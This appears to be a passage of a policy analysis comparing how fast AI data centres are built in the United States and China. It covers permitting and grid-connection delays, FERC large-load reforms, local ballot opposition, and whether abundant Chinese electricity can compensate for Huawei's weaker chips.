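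Huang counts from the start of construction, so his figure leaves out the time a developer spends beforehand on permits and grid applications. He did not name a project or say how large the supercomputer would be.

By Epoch AI's measurements, leading campuses take less than three years to start operating. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene took between 8 and 16 months, and each opened with more compute than Horinger has now. All eight buildings at Abilene were finished in less than two and a half years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

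Some very large campuses take closer to three years to complete. According to Baxtel, Microsoft had been developing its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, since 2023 and announced in 2026 that the data centre there was fully operational. But the site had only 369 MW of IT power in July, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that it will grow to 2,263 MW in 2028. Amazon's planned buildings at New Carlisle should all be running in March 2028, about four years after land clearing began.

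Huang's hospital comparison greatly exaggerates the difference between the countries in how fast they build data centres. He compared an American estimate for a whole data centre, including the computers, with an unusually fast Chinese hospital project. AI campuses take a similar time in both countries, measured from land clearing to first operation.

### Why the fastest campuses are not typical

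These build times come from a small group of successful projects with very rich owners. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre in its database only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed. It looks mainly for sites that will have at least 100 MW of IT power, and the database covers about 46% of the world's AI compute.

SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers a wider group of 138 American projects due to open in 2025. They average about 65 MW, far smaller than the campuses in the table. SynMax found that typical build times had fallen by five months and that large projects were finishing as quickly as small ones. This suggests that faster construction extends beyond a few famous sites, though SynMax also counted only projects that broke ground.

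Nearly 600 American data centres with more than 30 GW of capacity were supposed to open in 2026, but by April SynMax expected only about 200 to do so, with a total of around 10 GW.

Projects that do start can also take much longer than Colossus 2. Crews began clearing land in August 2025 at Shackelford, Texas, where OpenAI plans a 1,400 MW campus. Eleven months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still listed no working capacity. Colossus 2 had already been running for three months at the same point in its own construction.

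The Chinese examples are just as selective, because Cottier and Bye looked for the country's largest AI sites. Comparing Colossus 2 with Horinger therefore shows what the leading builders in each country can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how long an ordinary developer in Ohio or Guangdong has to wait.

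## American permits and grid connections: where projects lose time

An ordinary American developer has no finished factory to move into and no exemption from air permits. For a data centre of 100 megawatts (MW) to 1 gigawatt (GW), its longest wait will probably be for a grid connection. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports queues of one to three years across the United States and up to seven years in Northern Virginia. By comparison, the data centres at New Carlisle and Abilene went from land clearing to first operation in about 16 months.

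### From zoning to a grid connection

A developer who wants to build on farmland at the edge of a town usually needs the city or county to rezone the land first, after public hearings. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) says state and local zoning takes several years and is one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. Anthropic needs many data centres, so it has an interest in faster approvals. The paper's evidence on failures comes from a survey of wind and solar developers, so it is only a rough guide to data centres.

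A state or local agency then issues an air permit for the backup generators and any gas turbines. The wait depends on the state and the equipment, and a developer can often avoid the slowest kind of permit by reserving its diesel generators for emergencies. The developer also needs permits for wastewater and for rain running off the building site, and a federal permit if it fills in wetlands.

As with chip factories, a privately funded project on private land usually needs no review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) unless it requires a major federal permit. When a review is needed, a 2023 law gives agencies one year to finish a short assessment and two years to finish a full impact statement, though they can extend both deadlines.

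Meanwhile, the utility studies the grid to work out what equipment it would have to add. Large transformers, which change the voltage, are often the hardest part to get. Manufacturers build them to order, and the wait in North America now averages more than two years, up from one before the pandemic. If the site also needs a new long-distance power line, state commissions have to approve the route.

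| Step | Who decides or supplies | Reported time | Source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Up to several years | Permit |
| Air permit for a large source | State or local agency | 12 to 18 months for some projects | Permit |
| Full federal environmental review, if required | Federal agency | Two-year limit since 2023; earlier average 4.5 years | Permit |
| Grid connection for a data centre | Utility | 1 to 3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Utility procedure and construction |
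| Large transformer | Manufacturer | More than 2 years on average; up to 5 | Equipment shortage |
| New long-distance power line | State commissions and utility | More than 10 years on average | Permit and construction |

Some steps run in parallel, so the total delay is not simply the sum of these times. If permits take 12 months, construction another 18, and the grid connection 36 months from the same starting date, the site opens after 36 months. Halving the permit time would finish the building six months earlier, but the site would still have to wait for power. Cutting six months from the grid connection would open the site six months sooner.

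Developers who can't wait for a grid connection install their own gas turbines, as xAI did. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this takes one to two years and can let a data center open at least a year sooner. They think American projects would take about as long as German ones without this option.

### The queue for power plants

Data centres also depend on a second queue, for new power plants. A grid operator has to study each proposed plant before it can connect. In 2024, plants of more than 20 MW waited a median of 30 months for approval, and then took another 35 months to start operating. Plants completed in 2007 took 11 months to go from approval to operation.

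PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including Virginia and Ohio, has a queue for power plants but not for data centres. Local utilities handle data centres' requests and tell PJM how much demand to expect (PJM, 2026). Too few power plants are being built, and PJM expects to be about 6,800 MW short of generating capacity in the year that starts in June 2028. It attributes the shortfall to demand from data centres and other very large customers.

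A utility may therefore have a working line to a site and still be unable to guarantee it electricity at peak times. The shortfall is about as much power as seven 1 GW campuses would use at full load.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. The model covers equipment, construction, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the site's value at the end. In the United States, the data centre is worth roughly $10 billion, and a one-year delay reduces that by $543 million, or about 5.5%.

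| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |

At full capacity the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that, because most of the money still arrives later and the owner usually doesn't pay for the chips until the building is almost ready. If the chips had already arrived, the delay would cost more, because they would become outdated in a warehouse.

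The exact figures are less reliable than their order. In the model, the first six months of delay cost $353 million, the next six $190 million, and the six after that $334 million, an odd pattern. The results also depend heavily on what customers will pay for compute. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the data centre's value, so a year's delay lowers that value about as much as a 3% fall in revenue would.

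The study also estimates how long a project takes from approval to first operation. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The American figure is for a favourable state such as Texas and averages two cases, one with a grid connection and one with temporary turbines.

These estimates leave out China, which isn't one of the ten countries, and they leave out land purchase, zoning and early permits, the stages where local opposition has most of its effect. They show that once American projects have their approvals, they move faster than those in most other rich democracies. The lead is small, though, and another year of delay would move the United States from second to fifth place in the model's ranking by value.

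### Faster federal permits

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which covers data centres that need more than 100 MW and the power plants and lines that serve them. The order told agencies to find or create exemptions from detailed NEPA review, and to presume that a project doesn't need that review if federal money pays for less than half the project. It also told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise rules under the main air and water laws.

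The NEPA changes save little time for the typical private project, which wouldn't have faced a review anyway. They matter more for power lines and pipelines that cross federal land. Changes to air rules could help more sites, since nearly every large data centre has generators, but states and counties still issue most permits.

The order also opened federal land to data centres. The Energy Department chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and wanted data centres running there by the end of 2027. Anthropic had recommended leasing land from the Energy and Defense departments because it lets developers avoid state and local zoning. But leasing federal land can trigger a NEPA review, so developers may need a federal approval instead of a local one. Anthropic proposed a single review of data centres' typical effects, which officials could reuse for each site.

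Projects on federal land still need electricity. Some of the Energy Department's sites have high-capacity power lines left over from nuclear work, which may be worth more to a developer than avoiding zoning rules.

The main permitting bill in Congress has been the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025 by 221 votes to 196. The House version would narrow the range of effects that agencies must study under NEPA and would cut the time for filing a lawsuit from six years to 150 days. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

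The Supreme Court had already made such lawsuits harder to win. In May 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, it told lower courts to defer to agencies on how much a NEPA review must cover.

### New rules for connecting large customers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked it to speed up grid connections for very large users such as data centres, known as "large loads". FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules or propose better ones. It wanted quicker connection studies, protection for other customers from costs that data centres cause, and new kinds of service for users who can reduce their demand. For data centres built beside power plants, it also asked for clear terms and a way to study each plant and data centre together.

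The orders did less than the Trump administration had wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). They did not change any rules by themselves. RMI, an energy research group, points out that they also apply only to the six regional operators. Abilene and Colossus 2 are both outside those regions.

All six grid operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November (Gayed 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). FERC had not ruled on them by early December. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, which means by mid-March 2027.

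Under its plan, PJM would study new power plants and large customers together, in one year instead of two. It would also let a data centre connect before the utility finishes upgrading the grid, provided the data centre can cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. A customer would lose this service for 120 days after missing one instruction and permanently after missing a second.

By the Carnegie model's figures, a 100 MW data centre earns roughly $270,000 an hour at full capacity, and using this early service to connect a year sooner is worth $543 million. That would cover the revenue lost in about 2,000 hours of complete shutdown, and few customers would expect that many before the upgrades are finished. But if a single mistake led to a 120-day suspension, a site with no other power would lose nearly $800 million in revenue, more than it gained by connecting early. Batteries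 or on-site generators would make the risk easier to accept.

Some large customers dislike the plan even though PJM designed it partly for them. Miller (2026), who works for an association of companies that buy a lot of electricity, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that a "mega queue" would slow down both power plants and customers. PJM expects to save time by replacing several studies with one. But if a big project drops out of a combined study, engineers may have to recalculate the results for the others.

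Developers drop many connection requests because they often ask several utilities for power and build at only one site. MISO, the Midcontinent grid operator, wants to discourage this with a $250,000 application fee and a duty to pay for grid upgrades even if the customer never builds. The duty should deter developers who aren't serious much more than the fee, which is trivial for a data centre worth $10 billion.

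According to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026), the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid on the central plains, already has FERC's approval for a 90-day study track for large customers. These customers can take interruptible service for up to seven years while the Pool builds the upgrades.

In October, FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation. It found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The new proposals could face the same limits, because states control most of the rules for selling electricity to final customers.

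Reforms to the queue for power plants started earlier but have yet to show results. In June 2026 the trade group Advanced Energy United found significant progress in the rules but no evidence that operators were processing requests faster, according to Howland's *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform* (2026). In November FERC approved quicker studies for about 125 GW of plants and storage in MISO's queue.

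### Why residents object

Many residents fear that data centres will raise their electricity bills. When demand grows faster than supply, everyone in the region pays more for generating capacity. A utility that builds lines and substations for a data centre may also spread the cost over all its customers, who keep paying even if the data centre never opens.

The second worry is well founded. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* finds that only PJM and the Southwest Power Pool might meet FERC's standards for preventing such cost shifts. The other four operators had no rules designed to prevent them.

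Developers reply that they can cover the costs they create, and that a large new customer can lower other customers' bills where the grid has spare capacity, because it shares the fixed costs. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay rates that cover the full cost of serving its data centres. PJM plans to charge large customers for the new supply that would fill its 6,800 MW shortfall. Microsoft's promise won't bind other companies unless regulators turn it into a rule.

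People near planned sites also worry about water, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the loss of farmland, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Developers can save water by using chillers instead of evaporative cooling towers, but chillers use more electricity. Noise is harder to fix, as xAI's neighbours in Southaven found.

Environmental groups object most to on-site gas plants, which release carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a gas plant for a Google data centre in Texas that could emit more carbon dioxide a year than the city of San Francisco. Developers usually describe such plants as a temporary supply until the grid connection arrives, but if the connection takes seven years, neighbours will live near a running gas plant for a long time.

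Pollution from data centers often falls on communities that are already heavily polluted. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, notes that Black environmental organisers had fought these projects for years before the issue reached national politics.

Data centres can also endanger the grid. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Northern Virginia drawing nearly 4,000 MW unexpectedly disconnected and switched to backup generators. The loss of demand pushed up voltage and frequency, and operators had to act quickly to restore the balance. PJM has since proposed rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

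In return, supporters offer jobs, investment and property tax revenue. The tax argument is weaker where the state has given much of the revenue away. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented the exemption because the same politicians were closing schools for lack of money.

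### Bans, elections and lawsuits

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, which rules out any project of the size discussed here, and five others banned data centres altogether.

These are mostly small places, and a developer can look for land in the next county. But opposition extends well beyond them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. If Ohio's legislature passed one, developers would be temporarily unable to build new data centres in a state that hosts Meta's Prometheus and more than 200 others.

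Texas could matter more, because developers have relied on its quick approvals. Its governor-elect, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, had called on the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, to halt new projects until the legislature met and passed restrictions. The legislature meets in January 2027, about a week before Hinojosa takes office, so what matters now is which restrictions it passes.

James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption, but only state legislators can do that. In the Carnegie model, losing typical state tax incentives costs a project about as much as a six-month delay. Ending the exemption would make Texas projects less profitable but not slower, and developers have so far cared more about speed.

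Democrats in Congress may add to the pressure. After the election, Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

Opponents can also stop a project in court after officials have approved it. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield, because the county had approved it in December 2023 without giving the public proper notice. The developers appealed, but they had already lost 20 months.

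### Rivalry with China as an argument for speed

Supporters of faster approvals often point to China. FERC gave "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" as one reason for its June orders. Anthropic compared American delays with construction permits in China, which it said typically take three to six months. After the November elections, DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) treated American delays as a chance for China to catch up.

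Anthropic's comparison overstates the difference for most data centres. It compares ordinary Chinese construction permits with NEPA reviews and slow zoning cases, but many American projects need no NEPA review and some counties rezone quickly. Anthropic also attributes part of China's speed to laxer standards and says the United States should not copy China's system.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the argument more carefully. They write that China can override local opposition and direct money where it wants, but that it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. On this view, the United States has the advantage in chips, and a faster American grid would help it use that advantage. They therefore want democracies to gain ground relative to authoritarian states, and do not call for the whole world to build faster.

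This is a reasonable case for shortening the wait at sites where American companies have chips but no power. It helps much less in deciding who should pay for the power lines or whether a particular town should accept the noise. In its orders, FERC at least treats speed and protecting other customers as parts of the same problem. A state that shifts costs onto residents to save time may get more bans like those in Ohio.

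### Which delays the reforms would shorten

The federal permitting reforms mostly address NEPA, which affects few private data centres directly. Zoning affects nearly all of them, and local governments still control it except on federal land. After the November votes, zoning decisions are more likely to slow down than speed up.

FERC's work comes closer to addressing the main cause of delay, but PJM says that power plants and transmission lines aren't arriving quickly enough and that its planners can influence only the speed of their studies. A faster study helps most when later steps have to wait for it. If a utility orders a transformer only after a two-year study, and delivery takes two more years, cutting the study to one year moves the connection from year four to year three. If the developer pays for the transformer at the start, the connection has to wait two years for delivery anyway,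 so the shorter study saves no time.

Transformers and turbines are scarce, and no one can fix that by decree. Anthropic recommended loans for American manufacturers of both, and a government reserve of the equipment, but new factories need time and trained workers. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has sold everything it can make through 2028. A power plant that leaves PJM's queue a year early may therefore spend that year waiting for a turbine.

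## Can faster building make up for weaker chips?

American developers may wait years for a grid connection, while China has spare electricity. Some people therefore make the offset argument, which is that China can make up for its weaker chips by running more of them, and will pass the United States in compute once American companies run out of power.

### Huang, Musk and OpenAI on electricity

Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, made the fullest case that faster building can make up for weaker chips in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," Huang said. Developers can split AI work among many processors, so a company with weak chips can connect four or ten times as many of them. This raises the electricity bill, but Huang said energy in China was effectively free. He also said China had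 empty data centres with the power already connected, and more chipmaking capacity than it needed. In his view, China's 7-nanometre chips roughly match Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers trained most of today's models.

Elon Musk puts more weight on American shortages. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called electricity the limiting factor for AI and said companies would soon make more chips than they could turn on, "maybe even later this year". That month he predicted on a podcast that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI compute and would eventually solve its chip problem, according to investingLive. In July he told *The Economist* there was a "good chance" China would lead the world in AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk* (2026).

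OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), warned of an "electron gap" in a letter to the White House science office. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and asked for a national target of 100 GW a year. In a public version, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, OpenAI called electrons "the new oil".

Writers in China stress planning and engineering. *The Race to Power AI* (Pochelyntsev, 2026), published in the state-owned magazine *Beijing Review*, argues that the advantage goes to whoever can build computing, power stations and grids as one system. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao writes that China may not need to match Nvidia's individual chips if it can organise the chips it has into large, well-connected systems.

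Some of these people had something to gain. Huang wanted permission to sell chips to China, and the case for a ban is weaker if China can manage without them. OpenAI wanted faster permits and a tax credit that would cover AI servers and data centres. Their argument could still be right, but it needs all of the following to be true:

- a shortage of electricity limits American compute;
- extra electricity can make up for inefficient chips;
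- China can get enough chips to use its electricity.

### How much electricity Huawei's chips need

The limit on a single site also applies to a whole country. With chips measured in H100e:

**usable compute = the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ power per H100e)**

At Horinger, Huawei's chips need about 2.1 kilowatts (kW) of IT power per H100e. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, which would take about 1.9 GW to run. China's electricity generation grew by 480 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 55 GW on average. The chips Huawei makes in a year would therefore use 3 to 4% of one year's growth, or up to 5% with cooling.

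If China doubled its new power supply, the second term in the formula would rise, but usable compute would stay at 880,000 H100e. Adding 100,000 H100e of chips would raise usable compute by the full 100,000, because China could easily find the extra 0.2 GW to run them.

The same formula shows when electricity would start to matter:

| Chips to power | H100e | IT power at 2.1 kW each |
|---|---|---|
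| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 | 1.9 GW |
| Huawei's possible output in 2026 with enough memory | 3.8 million | 8 GW |
| Huawei's output in 2030, on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions | 12 to 18 million | 25 to 38 GW |
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 23 million | 48 GW |

China could probably supply enough electricity to match Nvidia's output with its own chips, but it would need about 26 times as much processing power as Huawei makes. The servers would need about 48 GW, or perhaps 60 to 70 GW with cooling. That is more than a year's growth in generation. China could supply it mostly by running its coal plants harder, since it had a margin of roughly 200 GW at the summer peak. Few other countries could do this, so electricity would be an advantage if chips were plentiful.

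These calculations assume that every site uses as much power per H100e as Horinger and that the chips reach their rated speed. They also leave out imported chips and chips already running. Epoch AI's figures for VNET's Ulanqab campus work out to 1.8 kW per H100e, a little less than at Horinger. Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT needs about 3.6 kW per H100e. At that rate, Huawei's 2026 output would take 3.2 GW and Nvidia's would take 83 GW. Since 3.2 GW is still small for China, the conclusion about 2026 is the same whichever power figure is used.

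### What electricity can and cannot replace

Extra electricity does make up for poor energy efficiency, and China has enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses roughly two and a half times as much power per H100e as the largest American sites. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) found a similar ratio, 2.6, between Huawei's large system and Nvidia's rack.

But weaker chips also use more silicon and memory for each unit of compute, and electricity can't replace either. A company can connect ten times as many Ascend chips only if manufacturers have made that many. Huang proposed this as a way to build one large cluster, which leaves fewer chips for everyone else.

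When the podcaster Patel raised this objection and asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered "Millions." Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026. Huang also said China had plenty of HBM2, an older kind of high-bandwidth memory, but Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out this year.

Huang's best evidence was that Huawei had just had a record year. The company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That shows strong demand, but the same article reports that Chinese factories can barely keep up, as one would expect if chips were the limit.

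His point about empty, fully powered data centres also counts against his own argument, because building another power station won't help where there is already electricity but no chips.

Better engineering can still get more out of the chips China has. Liao is right that a well-connected system can do more useful work than a badly connected one with the same chips. If Huawei can raise utilisation in large clusters from 20% to 35%, as it claims, the gain would be almost as large as from making twice as many chips. That would narrow a 26-fold difference to about 15-fold, if Nvidia's customers made no improvements of their own.

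### Does power limit the United States?

The United States is short of power where developers want it, and the shortage could last. David Fishman, an energy analyst, told Fortune (2025) that Chinese planners build ahead of demand, while American investors want their money back in three to five years, too soon for a power project that takes a decade to build and pay off. Yew and Wen report that the country also imports many of its transformers, some from China.

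National totals exaggerate the problem, though. OpenAI's Stargate programme is supposed to reach 10 GW over several years, about a fifth of the capacity the United States added in 2024.

By a rough estimate, new American data centres are only just keeping up with the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips this year. Each needs 2 to 2.5 kW, including power for the rest of the site, which makes 12 to 15 GW worldwide. If 72% of the chips go to the United States, they will need 8.5 to 10.6 GW there. In April SynMax expected about 10 GW of American data centres to open in 2026. Google's and Amazon's own chips need room too, although some chips will go into data centres that opened earlier. Musk's prediction that chips will sit waiting for power is therefore plausible, at least for some companies.

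Other evidence also suggests that there is no general surplus of chips. IFP reports that the big American cloud companies face growing backlogs for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips and say a lack of compute keeps them from meeting demand. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, so power has not stopped the largest projects.

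Where American chips do sit idle for lack of power, one more gigawatt of IT power would let a company run about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, more than Huawei will make this year. That is a good reason to speed up grid connections, but slow connections in the US don't give China any more chips.

### How long American building would have to stop

Suppose the United States added no compute while China's grew by a factor of g each year. If the United States started with R times as much compute as China, China would catch up after ln R / ln g years, the formula used earlier for lags.

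The US lead over China in chips located in each country is probably at least 8 to 1 at the end of 2026, and could be 13 to 1. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly output is about 25 to 1. The table shows how long Huawei would take to match Nvidia's yearly output if Nvidia's stayed at its 2026 level.

| China's yearly growth | From 8 to 1 | From 13 to 1 | From 25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
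| 3.3-fold | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.3 years | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.7-fold | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.1 years |

The 3.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's older estimate of world growth, and the 2.5-fold rate is its newer one. The 4.1-fold rate is the top of the older estimate's 90% interval, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

All three rates are generous to China. Under the earlier projection, compute inside China grew only 1.6- to 1.85-fold in 2026, so the last row is closer to its recent record. At the last row's rate, the United States would have to stop adding compute for almost four years to lose an 8-to-1 lead. After a one-year stop, the lead would still be nearly 5 to 1.

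A complete stop also seems very unlikely, because American companies could put new chips in the Gulf states or Europe, or replace old chips at sites that already have power. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Even if the real gain is only twofold, a company could double the compute at an old site without a new grid connection.

Slower American growth is more likely than none. If China's compute grows by a factor c each year and America's by a factor u, the time to parity is:

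**ln R / (ln c − ln u)**

If China grows 3.3-fold a year and the United States 2.5-fold, an 8-to-1 US lead would last seven and a half years. The formula gives no answer if China grows more slowly than the United States, as it probably did in 2026.

### What compute costs in each country

Cheap construction and power could also help China by letting companies buy more compute for the same money. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* tests this with a 400-megawatt data centre that runs for three years.

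About 312 megawatts of that would reach the AI systems, enough for 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks but only 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems, which are larger and use more power each. ChinaTalk then estimates how much of the hardware's processing power is usable in training. It assumes that chips often wait for data and that each byte read from memory allows 200 calculations, so it multiplies memory bandwidth by 200 to get usable processing power.

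| Cost over three years, in billions of dollars | United States, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| AI hardware | 5.60 | 4.16 | 13.83 |
| Electricity | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Staff | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total | 10.35 | 6.94 | 16.61 |
| Usable petaflops | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per usable petaflop | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |

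The Chinese site with Huawei's systems costs a third less in total than the American site, but 30% more per unit of usable compute. Free electricity would reduce its cost only from $54,000 to about $52,000 per petaflop. Pochelyntsev writes that data centres in western China cost 50 to 70% as much to build and run as those in the east. Halving every cost in the CloudMatrix column except hardware would bring the figure down to about $43,000 per petaflop, still slightly above the American one.

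In ChinaTalk's own numbers, a Chinese H200 site costs 75% more per petaflop than the American one, which doesn't support its conclusion that H200s would give China about as much compute per dollar as the United States gets. By October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server in China also cost about twice the $450,000 that ChinaTalk had assumed.

The result for Huawei depends on how one measures compute. ChinaTalk's method gives weight to memory bandwidth, where Huawei does comparatively well. Measured in H100e, the Chinese site would cost about 70% more per unit than the American one. Epoch AI's estimates for real sites fall in between, at about $79,000 per H100e at Horinger and $68,000 at VNET's campus, compared with $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

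A company like ByteDance, or a government that thinks AI is strategically important, could afford a cost penalty of 30 to 70%. If Huawei could deliver as many chips as customers wanted at these prices, China could afford to build on a large scale. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than the number of chips Huawei can deliver.

### When the argument would hold

A breakthrough in Chinese memory would most strengthen the case that faster building can make up for weaker chips. With enough memory, Huawei might have made 3.8 million H100e this year. SMIC's production of logic dies and the weakness of each chip would then limit it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have 17.5 times the processing power of Huawei's by next year, up from about seven times now. Models that need less memory bandwidth would also help Huawei, because it could use more of the slower memory that China already makes.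 But Nvidia is short of memory too and could use the same models.

Large American chip sales would have a faster effect. ChinaTalk's figures put an H200's power use at about 1.3 kW, including its share of the server and network, so the 3.4 million chips that sellers applied to export would need about 4.5 GW. China could supply that much power. The chips would cut the American lead at the end of 2026 from 8–13:1 to 4–6:1. IFP argues that the United States loses more compute than China gains with each H200 exported, because the same factory capacity could make stronger chips for American customers.

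Patel pointed out to Huang that if China has abundant power and too few chips, it can put every imported chip to use. A larger electricity advantage therefore strengthens the case against selling China chips, which is a problem for Huang's position. Huang answered that Huawei would fill the gap anyway, but Huawei's production figures don't support that.

A very large number of American chips would have to sit idle to matter. If American compute was going to grow 2.5-fold in a year but a third of the new chips had no power, it would grow twofold, and the American lead would be 6.4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Seven-eighths of all American AI chips would have to sit idle for the two countries to be level.

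China could also concentrate its chips in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese developer has enough compute to match the leading American ones. Fast construction and plentiful power would help with this, since few countries could quickly supply several gigawatts to a single site. But if Huawei put its entire 2026 output in one data centre, leaving none for other customers, the site would have about 60% of the compute that Colossus 2 has now. CSIS expects the strategy to fail once training one model takes millions of chips, which it thinks could happen by 2030.

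The argument that faster building can make up for weaker chips is more persuasive if cheap everyday use matters most in the AI race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that AI development has a finish line. On that view, training the best model may matter less than getting good models into the most offices and factories. Many everyday tasks don't need the best model, and Huawei's chips are better at generating text than at training models. The Chinese city of Ulanqab already promotes itself as the "capital of tokens", according to Caixin Global.

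Everyday use of AI also takes chips, however. Memory bandwidth is the better measure here, and by that measure Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory is 1.4% of Nvidia's this year. That is nearly three times its share of processing power, but still tiny. China could do well in everyday AI use if people mainly want small, cheap models, but its electricity would save little because power is a small part of the cost.

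### Forecasts for 2028 to 2031

The United States stays well ahead in forecasts based on chip supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory to be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Even Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, is less than Nvidia will make in 2026. McGuire forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

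Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, is more favourable to China. It forecasts that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031, with the United States at a little under 70%. But it measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips are less efficient. It estimates that China's current 11% is only about 5% when measured in H100 equivalents. If the difference in efficiency stays the same, 15% of the power in 2031 would give China about 7% of the compute.

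*Why America Wins*, a 2025 analysis by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a scenario in which China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it into one national project. The leading American company would still have a modest lead, with 15 to 20% of the world total. China's share now looks smaller than the group assumed.

Power becomes a more serious problem for the United States in these forecasts. Europe 2031 projects that the world's AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. American capacity would have to grow by roughly 40 GW or more a year, and Chinese capacity by about 10 GW. American companies could build some of their data centres abroad, but OpenAI's request for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year seems less excessive given that demand.

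Europe 2031 also projects that the world's yearly growth in compute will slow from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because the lithography machines that print advanced chips will be in short supply. Slower growth would give China its best chance to catch up. If American compute grew only 1.25-fold a year while China's doubled, an 8-to-1 lead would disappear in about four and a half years. To keep doubling, China would need far more memory and better chips, which would be harder to get than the electricity to run them.

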